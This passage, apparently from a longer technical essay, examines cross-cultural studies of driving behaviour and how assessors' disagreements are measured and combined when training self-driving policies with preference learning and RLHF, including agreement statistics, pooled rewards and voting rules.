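Recalibration made a larger difference to time to collision, which is a better candidate for a cultural habit because it reflects how much room drivers leave. In 100 randomly chosen cases from each country, it reduced the typical error from 5.5 to 1.8 seconds in China and from 5.3 to 0.42 seconds in the United States. However, the formula divides the distance between two cars by the size of their speed difference, so it also counts cars that are moving apart and cars in the next lane that would never collide. The number of neighbouring cars and their speeds therefore affect the result as much as caution does.

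Some of the reported errors are hard to trust. For example, the errors for speed and acceleration are identical to two digits, although the quantities have different units. To isolate the effect of culture, a study would have to compare drivers in matched scenes. It could, for instance, measure the gaps that German and Chinese drivers leave at 60 km/h in equally dense traffic under the same speed limit.

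### Entering a roundabout

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) came closer to matching the scenes than the lane-changing study did. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, they studied pairs of cars at roundabouts, with one car entering and the other already inside. They explained each driver's movements as a mixture of three motives. The egoistic motive is to pursue one's own speed, comfort and safety, and the courteous motive is to avoid disturbing the other driver's plans. The "confident" motive is to leave the other driver only one likely response, for example by speeding up to close a gap.

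One study estimated drivers' dominant motive from moment to moment at two roundabouts with yield signs, one American and one German. Drivers already inside behaved similarly at both. Among entering drivers, courtesy dominated 31.0% of the time at the American roundabout but only 14.4% at the German one, where confidence dominated about half the time.

This could be a cultural difference, but courtesy varied about as much between two American roundabouts. At the second, which had stop signs instead of yield signs, courtesy among entering drivers dominated 49% of the time, an 18-point difference from the first. The American and German roundabouts with yield signs differed by about 17 points. Since Wang, Sun and colleagues had only 25 pairs of cars from the American yield-sign roundabout and 26 from the German one, a difference in visibility or traffic volume could account for the gap between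 the countries.

Also, the model infers the motives from how the cars moved. A driver who speeds up to enter ahead of another car is classed as confident, even if that driver is just late for work.

### What people accept from an automated car

Researchers who study people's judgements can ask about motives directly instead of inferring them. In *Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles*, Edelmann, Stümper and Petzoldt (2021) described four situations to people in China, Germany, Japan and the United States. In each, an automated car either overtook or stayed in its lane, and its decision hindered another driver a lot or a little. Participants rated how acceptable the decision was.

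American and German participants rejected decisions that seriously hindered someone else, but preferred overtaking when the hindrance was slight. Japanese participants rejected decisions that hindered others. Chinese participants accepted all four decisions readily, with no significant differences between them.

The Chinese result may reflect how people use rating scales as much as what they think of overtaking, since some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Paired comparisons would remove this bias. But if Chinese participants did find all four decisions equally acceptable, most comparisons would be ties, and a reward model would learn little from them. Participants also only read short descriptions of the situations, so they had to imagine how much the other driver suffered.

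*Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2025) surveyed 157 people in the United States, Germany and Panama about how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. It scored the answers from 0 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive) and concluded that Panama needed either "a vastly different technology" or a completely different strategy for winning acceptance. *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2026) reanalysed the survey with slightly different numbers of people per country and drew a more cautious conclusion.

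| Average score in the 2026 analysis | United States (50 people) | Germany (66) | Panama (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own driving | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Driving wanted from the car | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Trust in the car's handling of motorway tasks | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Panamanians wanted a more conservative car than Americans (Cliff's delta 0.35) or Germans (0.31) did. The Panamanians were also older on average, and fewer of them had degrees. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, the difference between Panamanians and Germans in the driving they wanted was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.079). But it shrank only from 0.11 to 0.09, so the adjustment mostly made the estimate less certain.

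The adjustment probably can't fully correct for differences in recruitment. The American and German participants mostly came through PollPool, a website for finding survey participants, while the Panamanians were local contacts and people those contacts knew. The researchers had the questions translated by machine and reviewed by native speakers, but nobody translated them back into English to check that the meaning had not changed. All the answers about driving were self-reports, and Haselberger and colleagues' road study showed that such reports can match behaviour only weakly.

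Trust could also explain what looks like a cultural preference. Across all three countries, people who distrusted AI wanted a car that drove more conservatively than they did, by about 0.125 on the scale, whereas people who trusted it wanted roughly their own style. Panamanians had less trust in the car's ability to change lanes, brake and keep its distance. They may have asked for a gentle driving style because they doubted the car's skill, much as Dandekar and colleagues' participants preferred more caution after watching a car crash. If a developer treated this preference as Panamanian driving culture, the car would still drive too cautiously after people had learned to trust it.

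### Merging in Britain and Germany

Simulators let people experience a manoeuvre before they judge it. *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues, 2024) compares 27 drivers tested in Leeds with 32 from an earlier German experiment. Each participant joined a motorway beside another car, and later drove along it while another car joined from a slip road. The other car sped up, held its speed or slowed down, and participants rated how cooperative and how critical (dangerous) the encounter was.

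When the other car was joining, participants in both countries found it most cooperative and least dangerous if the car slowed down and pulled in behind them. Leaving aside stable differences between people, the other car's behaviour accounted for 62% of the variation in British ratings of cooperation.

When participants were joining the motorway, Germans gave the highest cooperation ratings when the car already on the motorway slowed down. The British showed no clear preference, and the other car's behaviour accounted for only 9% of the variation in their ratings. German participants always pulled in ahead of a car that slowed and behind one that sped up, while some British participants did the opposite. When participants were already on the motorway and a joining car slowed to let them pass, about a third of the British braked so hard that it ended up in front of them anyway.

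Ehrhardt and colleagues suggest that the British may tolerate uncertainty better, but they also give the road layout as a possible explanation. The simulated British slip road had two lanes, and some participants tried to force their way across from the wrong one, so they experienced less of the behaviour they were supposed to rate. The speed limits could matter too, because a car that sped up reached 130 km/h, which was the limit in the German experiment but about 17 km/h over the British one, so British participants may have been judging a car that broke the law.

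The participants' answers also changed with the method. Germans joining the motorway had rated slowing as the most cooperative behaviour, but when asked after the drives what they would prefer from the other car, they mostly wanted it to speed up or hold its speed. British participants most often chose speeding up, although they had given their best ratings to joining cars that slowed down. If the same people can reverse their preference between the simulator and a questionnaire, a difference between two countries' questionnaire answers is weak evidence of how people there want a car to drive.

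Ehrhardt and colleagues conclude that the differences between Britain and Germany are small enough for cars to drive the same way in both countries. That is plausible for joining a motorway, where both groups had the same preference. But two small groups of mostly young drivers, tested in different simulators, are too little evidence that British and German preferences are alike in general.

### What local custom has going for it

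Suppose, then, that better studies do find real differences between driving cultures. Should a driving policy follow them?

One reason is predictability. Drivers anticipate each other from habit, and where everyone creeps forward to claim a turn, a car that stands still seems to be giving way. An automated car that doesn't follow the habit will mislead other drivers. But people can also learn to expect something different from an automated car, as they do from a bus or a learner driver. In the merging experiment, British participants rated a joining car as more cooperative when a turquoise light band marked it as automated, even though it behaved identically without the band. Predictability therefore requires a car to be consistent and recognisable, and copying local drivers is only one way to achieve that.

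Coordination is a better reason. Suppose a car is about to join a motorway and doesn't know whether the driver alongside will make room. Let $q$ be the probability that the driver does. If the car goes and the driver doesn't make room, someone has to brake hard, at a cost of $H$. If the car waits although the driver has made room, both lose time, at a cost of $D$. Going has the lower expected cost when $(1-q)H < qD$, which means

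$$q > \frac{H}{H+D}$$

If hard braking is nine times as bad as the delay, the car should go only where more than 90% of drivers make room. With the same weighting, it should go in a city where 95% do and wait in one where 60% do. So even a developer who thinks good driving is the same everywhere needs local data, because the safest action depends on what other people are about to do.

Supporters of local custom can also appeal to consent, arguing that the people of a city have worked out how to share its streets and that a foreign company has no business correcting them. This argument is weaker because people often follow a custom without approving of it. Recordings of assertive driving would show a stable, widespread custom even if it left everyone worse off and many drivers wanted to abolish it, so finding out whether people consent requires asking them.

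The appeal to consent is right, though, that a policy that ignores local custom isn't neutral, because it learned its habits somewhere. A car trained on Californian recordings follows Californian customs in Tokyo, just as Lu and colleagues' archetype applies German ones in China. If the developer refuses to adapt the policy, local people have to live with another place's customs, which they had no part in making.

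### Customs that kill

The most serious objection to following local driving customs is that some of them kill people. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2023* estimates that 1.19 million people worldwide died on the roads in 2021, or about 15 per 100,000. By its estimates, the rate was roughly 3 in Germany, 14 in the United States and 17 in China.

These rates depend on more than driving customs. Americans drive more than Germans do, and road design, vehicles and emergency care also affect how many people die. Germany has a low death rate and no general speed limit on its motorways, so a country's overall rate can't show whether a particular custom is safe. But the rates do show how much is at stake when a developer treats local driving as the target. Where drivers commonly speed through villages or fail to stop at crossings, a policy that imitates these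 habits will help keep the death rate where it is.

Local driving customs also don't represent everyone who uses the road. Lu and colleagues define driving culture by what drivers do, and their recordings show only vehicles on motorways. Yet according to the World Health Organization, more than half of the people who die on the roads are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If cars in a city never stop at crossings, pedestrians adapt by waiting for a gap or running. A recording would show a convention that works smoothly, although pedestrians follow it only because the cars could injure them.

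A country doesn't have one driving culture. In Tolbert and Nojoumian's survey, country, age, gender and education together explained only about 8% of the variation in how people wanted a car to drive. People typically differed from their national average by about 0.2 on the scale, more than the 0.14 gap between the American and Panamanian averages. Some of that spread will be measurement error, but a policy tuned to the national average would still suit many people badly. A sample of 111 km of American driving comes from particular drivers on particular roads, and treating it as the country's driving culture gives those drivers a great deal of influence.

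### Following conventions that coordinate

A sensible middle position is to follow customs that help people coordinate and reject those that shift risk onto others. One test is how a single car breaking the custom would affect other people's safety if everyone else kept to it. If it would put them in more danger, as driving on the left in Germany would, the custom helps people coordinate and the car should follow it. If it would make them safer, as stopping at a crossing that others speed through would, the custom mainly shifts risk and the car has good reason to break it.

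Yielding at merges mostly passes this test. It matters little whether the car on the motorway or the car on the slip road usually goes first, as long as both drivers expect the same thing. If they don't, both may brake, as happened when British participants braked for a car that was already braking for them. A policy should therefore learn who usually gives way at each kind of junction and act accordingly, within the local right-of-way rules.

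But the test has to include everyone nearby. In the merging experiment, cars that slowed down dropped to 50 km/h on roads with limits of 113 and 130 km/h. Participants rated this only from the position of the driver it was meant to help, not from that of someone approaching from behind, who would have had to brake hard or swerve. Even where making room is the custom, the policy should limit how sharply it brakes to do so.

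Speeding with the flow is harder to defend. Its supporters argue that a car at the limit becomes an obstacle because faster drivers have to brake or overtake. This argument has some force on a motorway. If traffic is moving at 115 km/h where the limit is 100, a car that joins at 100 needs a larger gap, and drivers behind it will have to change lanes. But the car can wait for that gap and then stay in the slow lane. Driving at 115 would also give it 32% more kinetic energy in a crash than driving at 100, and would help sustain the custom of speeding.

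On a city street, the argument for speeding fails. Suppose two drivers see a child step into the road, one travelling at the limit of 50 km/h and the other with the flow at 60. Both take a second to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared. The slower car stops after about 28 metres, a point at which the faster car is still doing about 40 km/h. Drivers behind can easily see a car that keeps to the limit and slow down for it, so speeding with the flow does little to coordinate traffic, while the child bears most of the risk. Like Tesla's rolling stop, speeding is also already illegal.

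Some customs both coordinate people and shift risk. In a dense city centre, a car that never edges forward at a busy crossing may never get across, and drivers behind it will start to overtake. Edging forward signals to pedestrians that the car is about to move, but it also pressures them to give up their turn. The test doesn't resolve this case, because departing from the custom makes some people safer and others less safe. A developer needs to ask local people, particularly pedestrians, how much edging is acceptable.

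### Adapting a car to Tokyo

Developers are taking learned driving policies into new driving cultures. The South African newspaper Business Day reported in 2026 that Nissan, Uber and the British company Wayve planned to start a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo by late that year. Nissan was also testing a driver-assistance system that uses Wayve's technology and planned to launch the system in some vehicles in Japan in 2027.

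The newspaper's reporter rode for 30 minutes through busy Tokyo streets in a Nissan prototype, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car kept safe distances, gave priority to pedestrians and didn't try to force its way into gaps. It correctly overtook a stationary vehicle partly blocking its lane, but once signalled one street too early, which could have confused other drivers. The reporter compared its restraint to that of a well-trained human driver.

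That comparison is about careful and competent driving, and it doesn't show that the car drives as people in Tokyo do. The car's restraint may come from Japanese recordings, from Wayve's experience elsewhere or from Nissan's choices. The reporter described Tokyo's drivers as generally disciplined, so a cautious policy might fit in there without having learned anything local. A city where drivers fill every gap would be a harder test, and the reporter wondered how such a car would cope with potholes, erratic driving and broken traffic lights in South Africa.

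A visiting journalist assessed this ride as a passenger. Business Day describes no assessment by people who drive, cycle or walk in Tokyo. Nissan and Wayve may well collect such judgements privately, and could do so easily. They could show local taxi drivers, cyclists and pedestrians the same merge or crossing, each from their own point of view, as handled by the policy before and after it learned from Japanese roads. If local people couldn't tell the two versions apart, or preferred the earlier one, the developers would know that the extra recordings had taught the car little that people in Tokyo value.

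## What disagreement among assessors consists of

Assessors who live in the same city and drive in the same traffic still disagree. Suppose a developer shows ten of them a late and an early lane change in the same scene, and six choose the late one. The other four may have been careless, or they may believe that drivers should pull out early. A developer who can't tell which might change labels that record a real preference or train on careless ones.

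### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are slips. For example, an assessor on the two-hundredth pair of the day might mean to choose the left clip but press the key for the right one. They would probably answer differently after a break.

Assessors may also disagree because they have different information or perceive the scene differently. As the car pulls out, for example, one may notice a motorcycle coming up in the next lane while another is watching the van ahead and misses it. They may interpret a word such as "natural" differently, too.

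Assessors who see the same thing can still apply different thresholds. Two assessors might agree that a gap can be too small, but one objects to anything below 20 metres and the other to anything below 35. They would disagree about a 25-metre gap but agree about gaps of 15 or 40 metres.

Finally, assessors can hold different values. Suppose pulling out now saves the rider ten seconds and delays a driver in the next lane by two seconds. Two assessors might accept these numbers but still disagree, because one thinks the car should go since progress matters more, and the other thinks it should wait to be courteous.

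Better labelling, such as scheduled breaks, views from several cameras and precisely worded questions, removes most slips and many differences in information. Differences in thresholds and values will remain, because they aren't mistakes. If a labelling guide required everyone to reject gaps under 30 metres, the labels would match, but the assessors would be applying the guide's threshold instead of their own.

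Some disagreement in numerical scores is only about how people use the scale, since one person's 7 can be another's 8. Asking people to compare items instead reduces this problem. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings and to compare them in pairs. Agreement measured by Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores. It was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

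Comparisons should help in the same way when all assessors want more of the same thing, such as smoother braking. They help less with the timing of a lane change, because a car can pull out too early or too late. Someone whose ideal distance for pulling out is 25 metres and someone whose ideal is 45 will choose different clips however the developer asks.

### How to tell the sources apart

The simplest test is to show people the same pair twice, some days apart. An assessor who slips on 5% of pairs, at random, will repeat their answer 90.5% of the time ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). Two assessors with the same preferences and the same rate of slips would agree just as often. If each person repeats their own answers 90% of the time but any two people agree on only 60% of pairs, slips can't explain most of the disagreement.

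An assessor who changes their answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences, through weak ones that people partly form while answering, to responses with no preference behind them. Someone who has never thought about when to pull out behind a van may well choose differently a week later. More careful labelling would not help, because that person has no settled view to record.

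To test whether people disagree because they have different information, the developer can supply the missing information and ask again. If their answers converge once they have all seen the view from the rear camera, they disagreed because some of them didn't know about the motorcycle. Bellet and colleagues saw something similar when signals on the car brought older pedestrians' safety ratings closer to those of younger ones.

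To separate thresholds from values, the developer could first vary only the gap, in steps from 15 to 45 metres, and find the smallest gap at which each assessor accepts the lane change. The developer could then vary the delay to the driver behind and measure how much that smallest gap changes. If two assessors start from different gaps but both require 5 metres more when the delay doubles, they mostly differ in their thresholds. If one requires 15 metres more and the other requires no more, they probably value courtesy differently.

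Comparing groups of assessors can reveal patterns that an overall average hides. If cyclists consistently reject a pass that other assessors accept, random slips probably don't explain the difference. But the groups may have noticed different things, so the developer should first give everyone the same information. Finding no difference between men and women, or between old and young, proves little, because the disagreement may depend on some other characteristic.

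The spread of many people's answers to the same item can also help distinguish mistakes from conflicts of values. Mistakes scatter a few answers around a common one, while a conflict of values can produce two clusters with little in between. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined data sets in which several people had judged the same texts, and found that disagreement often formed clusters or opposite poles instead of small variations around an average. Those judgments were about text, not driving, but a developer can run the same check on any driving clip that enough people have scored.

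### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which assessors give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two assessors each accept 90 of 100 clips. They accept the same 82, reject the same 2 and disagree about 16, so their raw agreement is 84%. But two people who each accepted 90% of clips at random would agree on 82% of them on average.

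Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here $\kappa$ is $(0.84-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa in this form compares two assessors and counts every difference equally. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of assessors, allows for missing labels and can treat some differences as larger than others:

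$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between labels that different assessors gave the same clip, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole data set. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, so scores of 7 and 8 can count as closer than scores of 2 and 8.

Neither measure shows whether the labels are right or whether other people would agree with them. Three assessors who follow a guide that rejects gaps under 30 metres can reach an alpha of 1 even if half the city's drivers accept gaps of 20. A high alpha suggests that another person with the same training would produce much the same labels, but members of the public haven't had that training.

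### Three annotators and an oil spill

*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed agreement figures for driving decisions. To test whether vision-language models respond sensibly to unusual objects on the road, the NVIDIA researchers used an image editor to insert 50 kinds of object into 29 road scenes, making 1,768 images. For each image, three annotators independently named every acceptable combination of a speed action (such as slowing down or stopping) and a steering action (such as keeping the lane or nudging left).

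All three annotators named identical sets of acceptable actions for 78.51% of images. The other 380 images (21.49%) went to adjudication. Requiring identical sets is strict, because one extra action from one annotator counts as a disagreement. To calculate alpha, the researchers used the MASI distance, which gives partial credit when sets overlap.

| Inserted object | Images with any disagreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
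|---|---|---|
| Living being (e.g. dog, cyclist) | 20.69% | 0.817 |
| Solid object (e.g. traffic cone, ladder) | 18.73% | 0.815 |
| Road hazard (e.g. pothole, oil spill) | 35.63% | 0.692 |
| Full blockage (e.g. fallen tree) | 16.55% | 0.783 |
| Harmless object (e.g. shadow, plastic bag) | 16.32% | 0.771 |
| All images | 21.49% | 0.825 |

Road hazards made up a fifth of the images but a third of the disagreements. Tang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about whether to continue cautiously in the lane, steer around the hazard or stop.

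Alpha is higher for all images together than for any single category, which shows how much it depends on the mix of scenes. Annotators give similar answers to most harmless objects, so labels drawn at random from that category are often close and $D_e$ is small. Adding dogs and fallen trees makes the labels more varied and raises $D_e$. A developer could therefore report a higher alpha by including more varied scenes, without any two assessors agreeing more often.

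The design of *CoLT-Drive* also removed several causes of disagreement. The annotators knew what each object was and where it lay, so they did not have to guess whether a dark patch was a pothole or a stain. Tang and colleagues chose scenes in which a person could decide on the correct action, and left out those dominated by traffic lights or dense queues, where questions of courtesy mostly arise. A template proposed candidate actions before the human review, and if the annotators saw these proposals, some of their agreement may come from the template.

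Most of the remaining disputes were about how strongly to respond, whether to steer around the object and on which side, and whether to slow down for an object the car could drive over. The assessors seem to have had different thresholds and judged the available space differently. Assessors could easily agree less often about a merge in heavy traffic.

### What reconciliation discards

The *CoLT-Drive* annotators resolved their disagreements one action at a time. They removed unsafe steering directions, sometimes added more cautious alternatives, and didn't automatically keep every action an annotator had named. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes such as steering towards the obstacle. Keeping a set of acceptable actions also preserves more of their disagreement than a single correct answer would.

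Suppose two annotators would slow down and stay in the lane before an oil spill, while the third would steer around it. If the final set contains both actions, it doesn't show the two-to-one split. If it contains only one, the dissenting view is lost. The final set also doesn't show whether the same annotator was the cautious one in most of the 380 disputes, which would suggest a different threshold, or whether the cautious annotator varied from case to case, as we would expect from slips.

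Adjudicating one image can affect the label of another. Tang and colleagues made a second version of each image without the surrounding vehicles. They labeled it with the original's adjudicated set of actions plus any that removing the vehicles made safe. These 1,768 additional labels have no separate agreement figure.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used reconciliation on a larger scale to judge computer-generated driving videos. Ten annotators worked in two groups, and both groups scored every video from 1 to 10 on realism, physical plausibility, consistency over time and the safety of the traffic's behaviour. When the groups' ratings diverged, the annotators evaluated the video again. The resulting data set has 26,808 scoring records with written reasons and took more than 930 hours to produce.

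Separate groups are a good check on physical plausibility, because if one group misses a car passing through a lorry, a second look should catch it. Behavioural safety is harder to check this way, because Liang and colleagues define it partly by "common driving norms", and two groups might have different norms in mind. Re-evaluation then replaces a real difference with a single score, and any agreement measured afterwards will be partly a result of that process. The videos also averaged only about 2 to 3 points, and when most scores are that low, even careless annotators will often agree.

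*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still lose that diversity if their last step reduces several acceptable answers to one target. Developers can avoid most of this loss with little effort by storing each assessor's original label, an anonymous identifier and the reason for any later change.

### What a pooled reward does with a 60–40 split

Many RLHF systems skip adjudication and use a pooled reward. Suppose 60% of assessors always prefer the late lane change and 40% always prefer the early one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels with a reward gap of

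$$r(\text{late})-r(\text{early})=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.405$$

It would learn exactly the same gap if every assessor wavered and chose the late change 60% of the time.

Tuning then exaggerates the gap. With the penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi(\tau \mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau \mid o)\,\exp\big(r(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

If the base policy makes both lane changes equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned policy's odds of a late change are $e^{4.05}$, or about 58 to 1, so it chooses the late change about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general rule that training raises the assessors' preferences to the power $1/\beta$. The rule also holds for DPO. At $\beta = 1$, the policy would choose the late change 60% of the time, but the power rises to 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.01$.

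A developer need not aim for a policy that chooses the late change 60% of the time, since other drivers would struggle to predict a car that chose at random. Choosing the late change 98% of the time does little harm if all the assessors waver, but if 40% of them firmly want the early change, the policy almost always drives in a way they dislike. The developer can't tell from the pooled reward which situation applies.

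The base policy can further reduce a minority's influence on the tuned policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which a very lopsided base model overwhelms people's preferences. If the recorded drivers pulled out early 1% of the time and 40% of assessors want the policy to do so, the tuned policy would pull out early only 0.7% of the time, even at $\beta = 1$.

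### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what happens to such labels. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The term covers all four sources of disagreement: who the assessor is, whether they noticed the motorcycle, how they understood the question and whether they made a careless mistake.

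Standard preference learning with hidden context provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a lane change is the share of judgements in which it beats an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. For example, if there are two alternatives, and everybody prefers the lane change to one and 60% prefer it to the other, it scores 0.8.

The proof assumes a finite set of options, unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any score. With driving data, however, developers choose which pairs to show, labels are limited, and a neural network tends to give similar clips similar scores. The result is therefore a guide to how a pooled reward will behave, but it doesn't guarantee a particular ranking.

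Comparisons also don't record how strongly assessors prefer one option to the other. Suppose a car can squeeze past a cyclist or wait behind her. For 60% of assessors, passing is better by 1 point, and for the other 40% it is worse by 5 points. Waiting is better by 1.4 points on average, but 60% of the labels will be for passing, so the reward model will score passing higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. Random errors of judgement might meet this requirement, but the cyclist example doesn't, because people all value waiting equally but value passing differently. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always identify the option with the highest average utility from comparisons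 alone, even with unlimited labels.

A developer who wants to know how strongly people feel has to ask for more than comparisons, for instance how many seconds of delay an assessor would accept to avoid the pass. But as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

Later work has extended the result. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the Borda count does not select the option with the highest total utility because no single comparison of all the options ranks that option first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

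### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should give each option a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version, clip $a$ gets a mean $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and the probability that an assessor prefers it to clip $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lane change that some people like and others hate should get a large spread. In another version, the model assigns probabilities to a series of evenly spaced reward levels.

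The researchers then calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that the visible features explain. They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With the mean-and-spread version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two sets mixed together. The drop revealed the mixture even though the model had no information about which question each label answered. A driving developer could use the same test to check whether assessors understood "natural" differently.

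The distribution also allows more cautious training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers used the version with reward levels and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution, that figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. In driving, this approach would steer the policy away from manoeuvres that some people strongly dislike. It would also give those people a great deal of power over everyone else's journey, and a large spread could mean either that they object on principle or that they misread the scene.

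The spread can also be hard to estimate. A 60–40 split fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels, which fix the scale. For driving, assessors could mark each clip as acceptable or unacceptable as well as comparing clips.

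The spread of judgements on each clip still doesn't identify groups of assessors, because it doesn't show whether the same people like late lane changes and short following distances. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that together account for the conflicting judgements without using assessors' identities, which is useful when a data set doesn't record them. But if 60% of labels favour late changes and 60% favour short distances, the totals alone fit several different divisions of the public. A developer who has linked each label to an anonymous assessor can check which division is correct.

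### When disagreement is noise

Other researchers treat disagreement as error around one true reward. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots to walk, run and handle objects using labels from 100 artificial annotators per task. The annotators differed in how randomly they chose, how short-sighted they were, how often they made mistakes, up to 20% of the time, and how readily they called a tie. Their method keeps the learned rewards within a narrow range and combines several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones. It recovered much of the performance lost to inconsistent labels.

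Despite the title, no humans supplied these labels. The experiment shows that the method can find a shared goal behind unreliable labels. But the program calculated every annotator's answers from the same true reward, so the experiment can't show what happens when people want different things.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption and finds that a less reliable assessor can be more informative. An assessor who never errs will always choose a 30-metre gap over a 28-metre one, which reveals only which gap is better. An assessor who occasionally picks the shorter gap also reveals that the two are almost equally good. This inference is sound if the assessors share a goal. If they don't, an algorithm that relies on it will wrongly treat strong disagreement between them as evidence that the options are almost equally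 good.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that annotators can differ in their values as well as in their expertise, attention and consistency. A reliability score for each person captures only some of these differences. If a developer estimates reliability by how often a person's labels match a shared reward, a cyclist who consistently rejects close passes that most assessors accept will look unreliable. The system will then give her labels less weight, even though she never made a mistake.

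Treating disagreement as noise is fair when better evidence would settle the question, such as whether the car crossed a solid line or touched a kerb. It may also be fair for a matter of taste if repeated labels show that assessors differ from one another no more than they differ from their own earlier labels. It isn't fair when each assessor answers consistently but they disagree with one another about a safe lane change, because averaging their answers would overrule the smaller group.

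## Rules for combining assessors' judgements

Assessors may still disagree about a safe lane change after a developer has corrected their slips and given them all the same information. The car can make only one lane change at a time, so the developer needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements into one choice or ranking. Fitting a pooled reward already applies such a rule, because a pooled reward ranks options roughly by Borda count. Other rules can lead to a different lane change from the same judgements.

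### One scene and six rules

A car is catching up with a slower one and can pull out 60, 40 or 20 metres behind it. All three lane changes are legal and safe. The assessors score each one from 0 to 10 and fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of assessors | Score for 60 m | Score for 40 m | Score for 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 45% | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Early | 40% | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 15% | 9 | 10 | 0 |

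Six common rules give three different answers.

| Rule | 60 m | 40 m | 20 m | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places (plurality) | 40% | 15% | 45% | 20 m |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 40 m |
| Borda (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second, per 100 assessors) | 95 | 115 | 90 | 40 m |
| Acceptability (share scoring it 5 or more) | 55% | 60% | 45% | 40 m |
| Mean score | 7.15 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 60 m |
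| Worst-off group (lowest group score) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 60 m |

Suppose the developer had recruited differently, so that 30% of the assessors were in the late group, 55% in the early group and 15% in the middle group. Each group's preferences are the same as before, but all six rules now give 60 metres. Recruitment can therefore matter more than the rule, and a developer who spends months comparing rules but finds assessors through a motoring club may have put that effort into the wrong problem.

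In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose both the assessors and the rule for combining their judgements, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner. They propose asking a jury, instead of a single assessor, to rank the candidate outputs. The developer would apply a stated rule to the jury's rankings and train the reward model on the result.

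### Rules that need only rankings

The developer can count first places by showing each assessor all the candidate lane changes, asking for a favourite, and training the reward model to predict how many people will pick each one. This rule favours the largest group that agrees on a favourite, so in the example it selects 20 metres, which 55% of the assessors put last. Adding a similar option can also change the winner. If the developer adds a lane change at 22 metres and the late group splits evenly between 20 and 22, each gets 22.5% and 60 metres wins with 40%. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the same fault with a restaurant that loses a vote once someone lists its two floors as separate options. Software that proposes trajectories tends to produce many near-copies, so the winner could depend on how the software spaces them.

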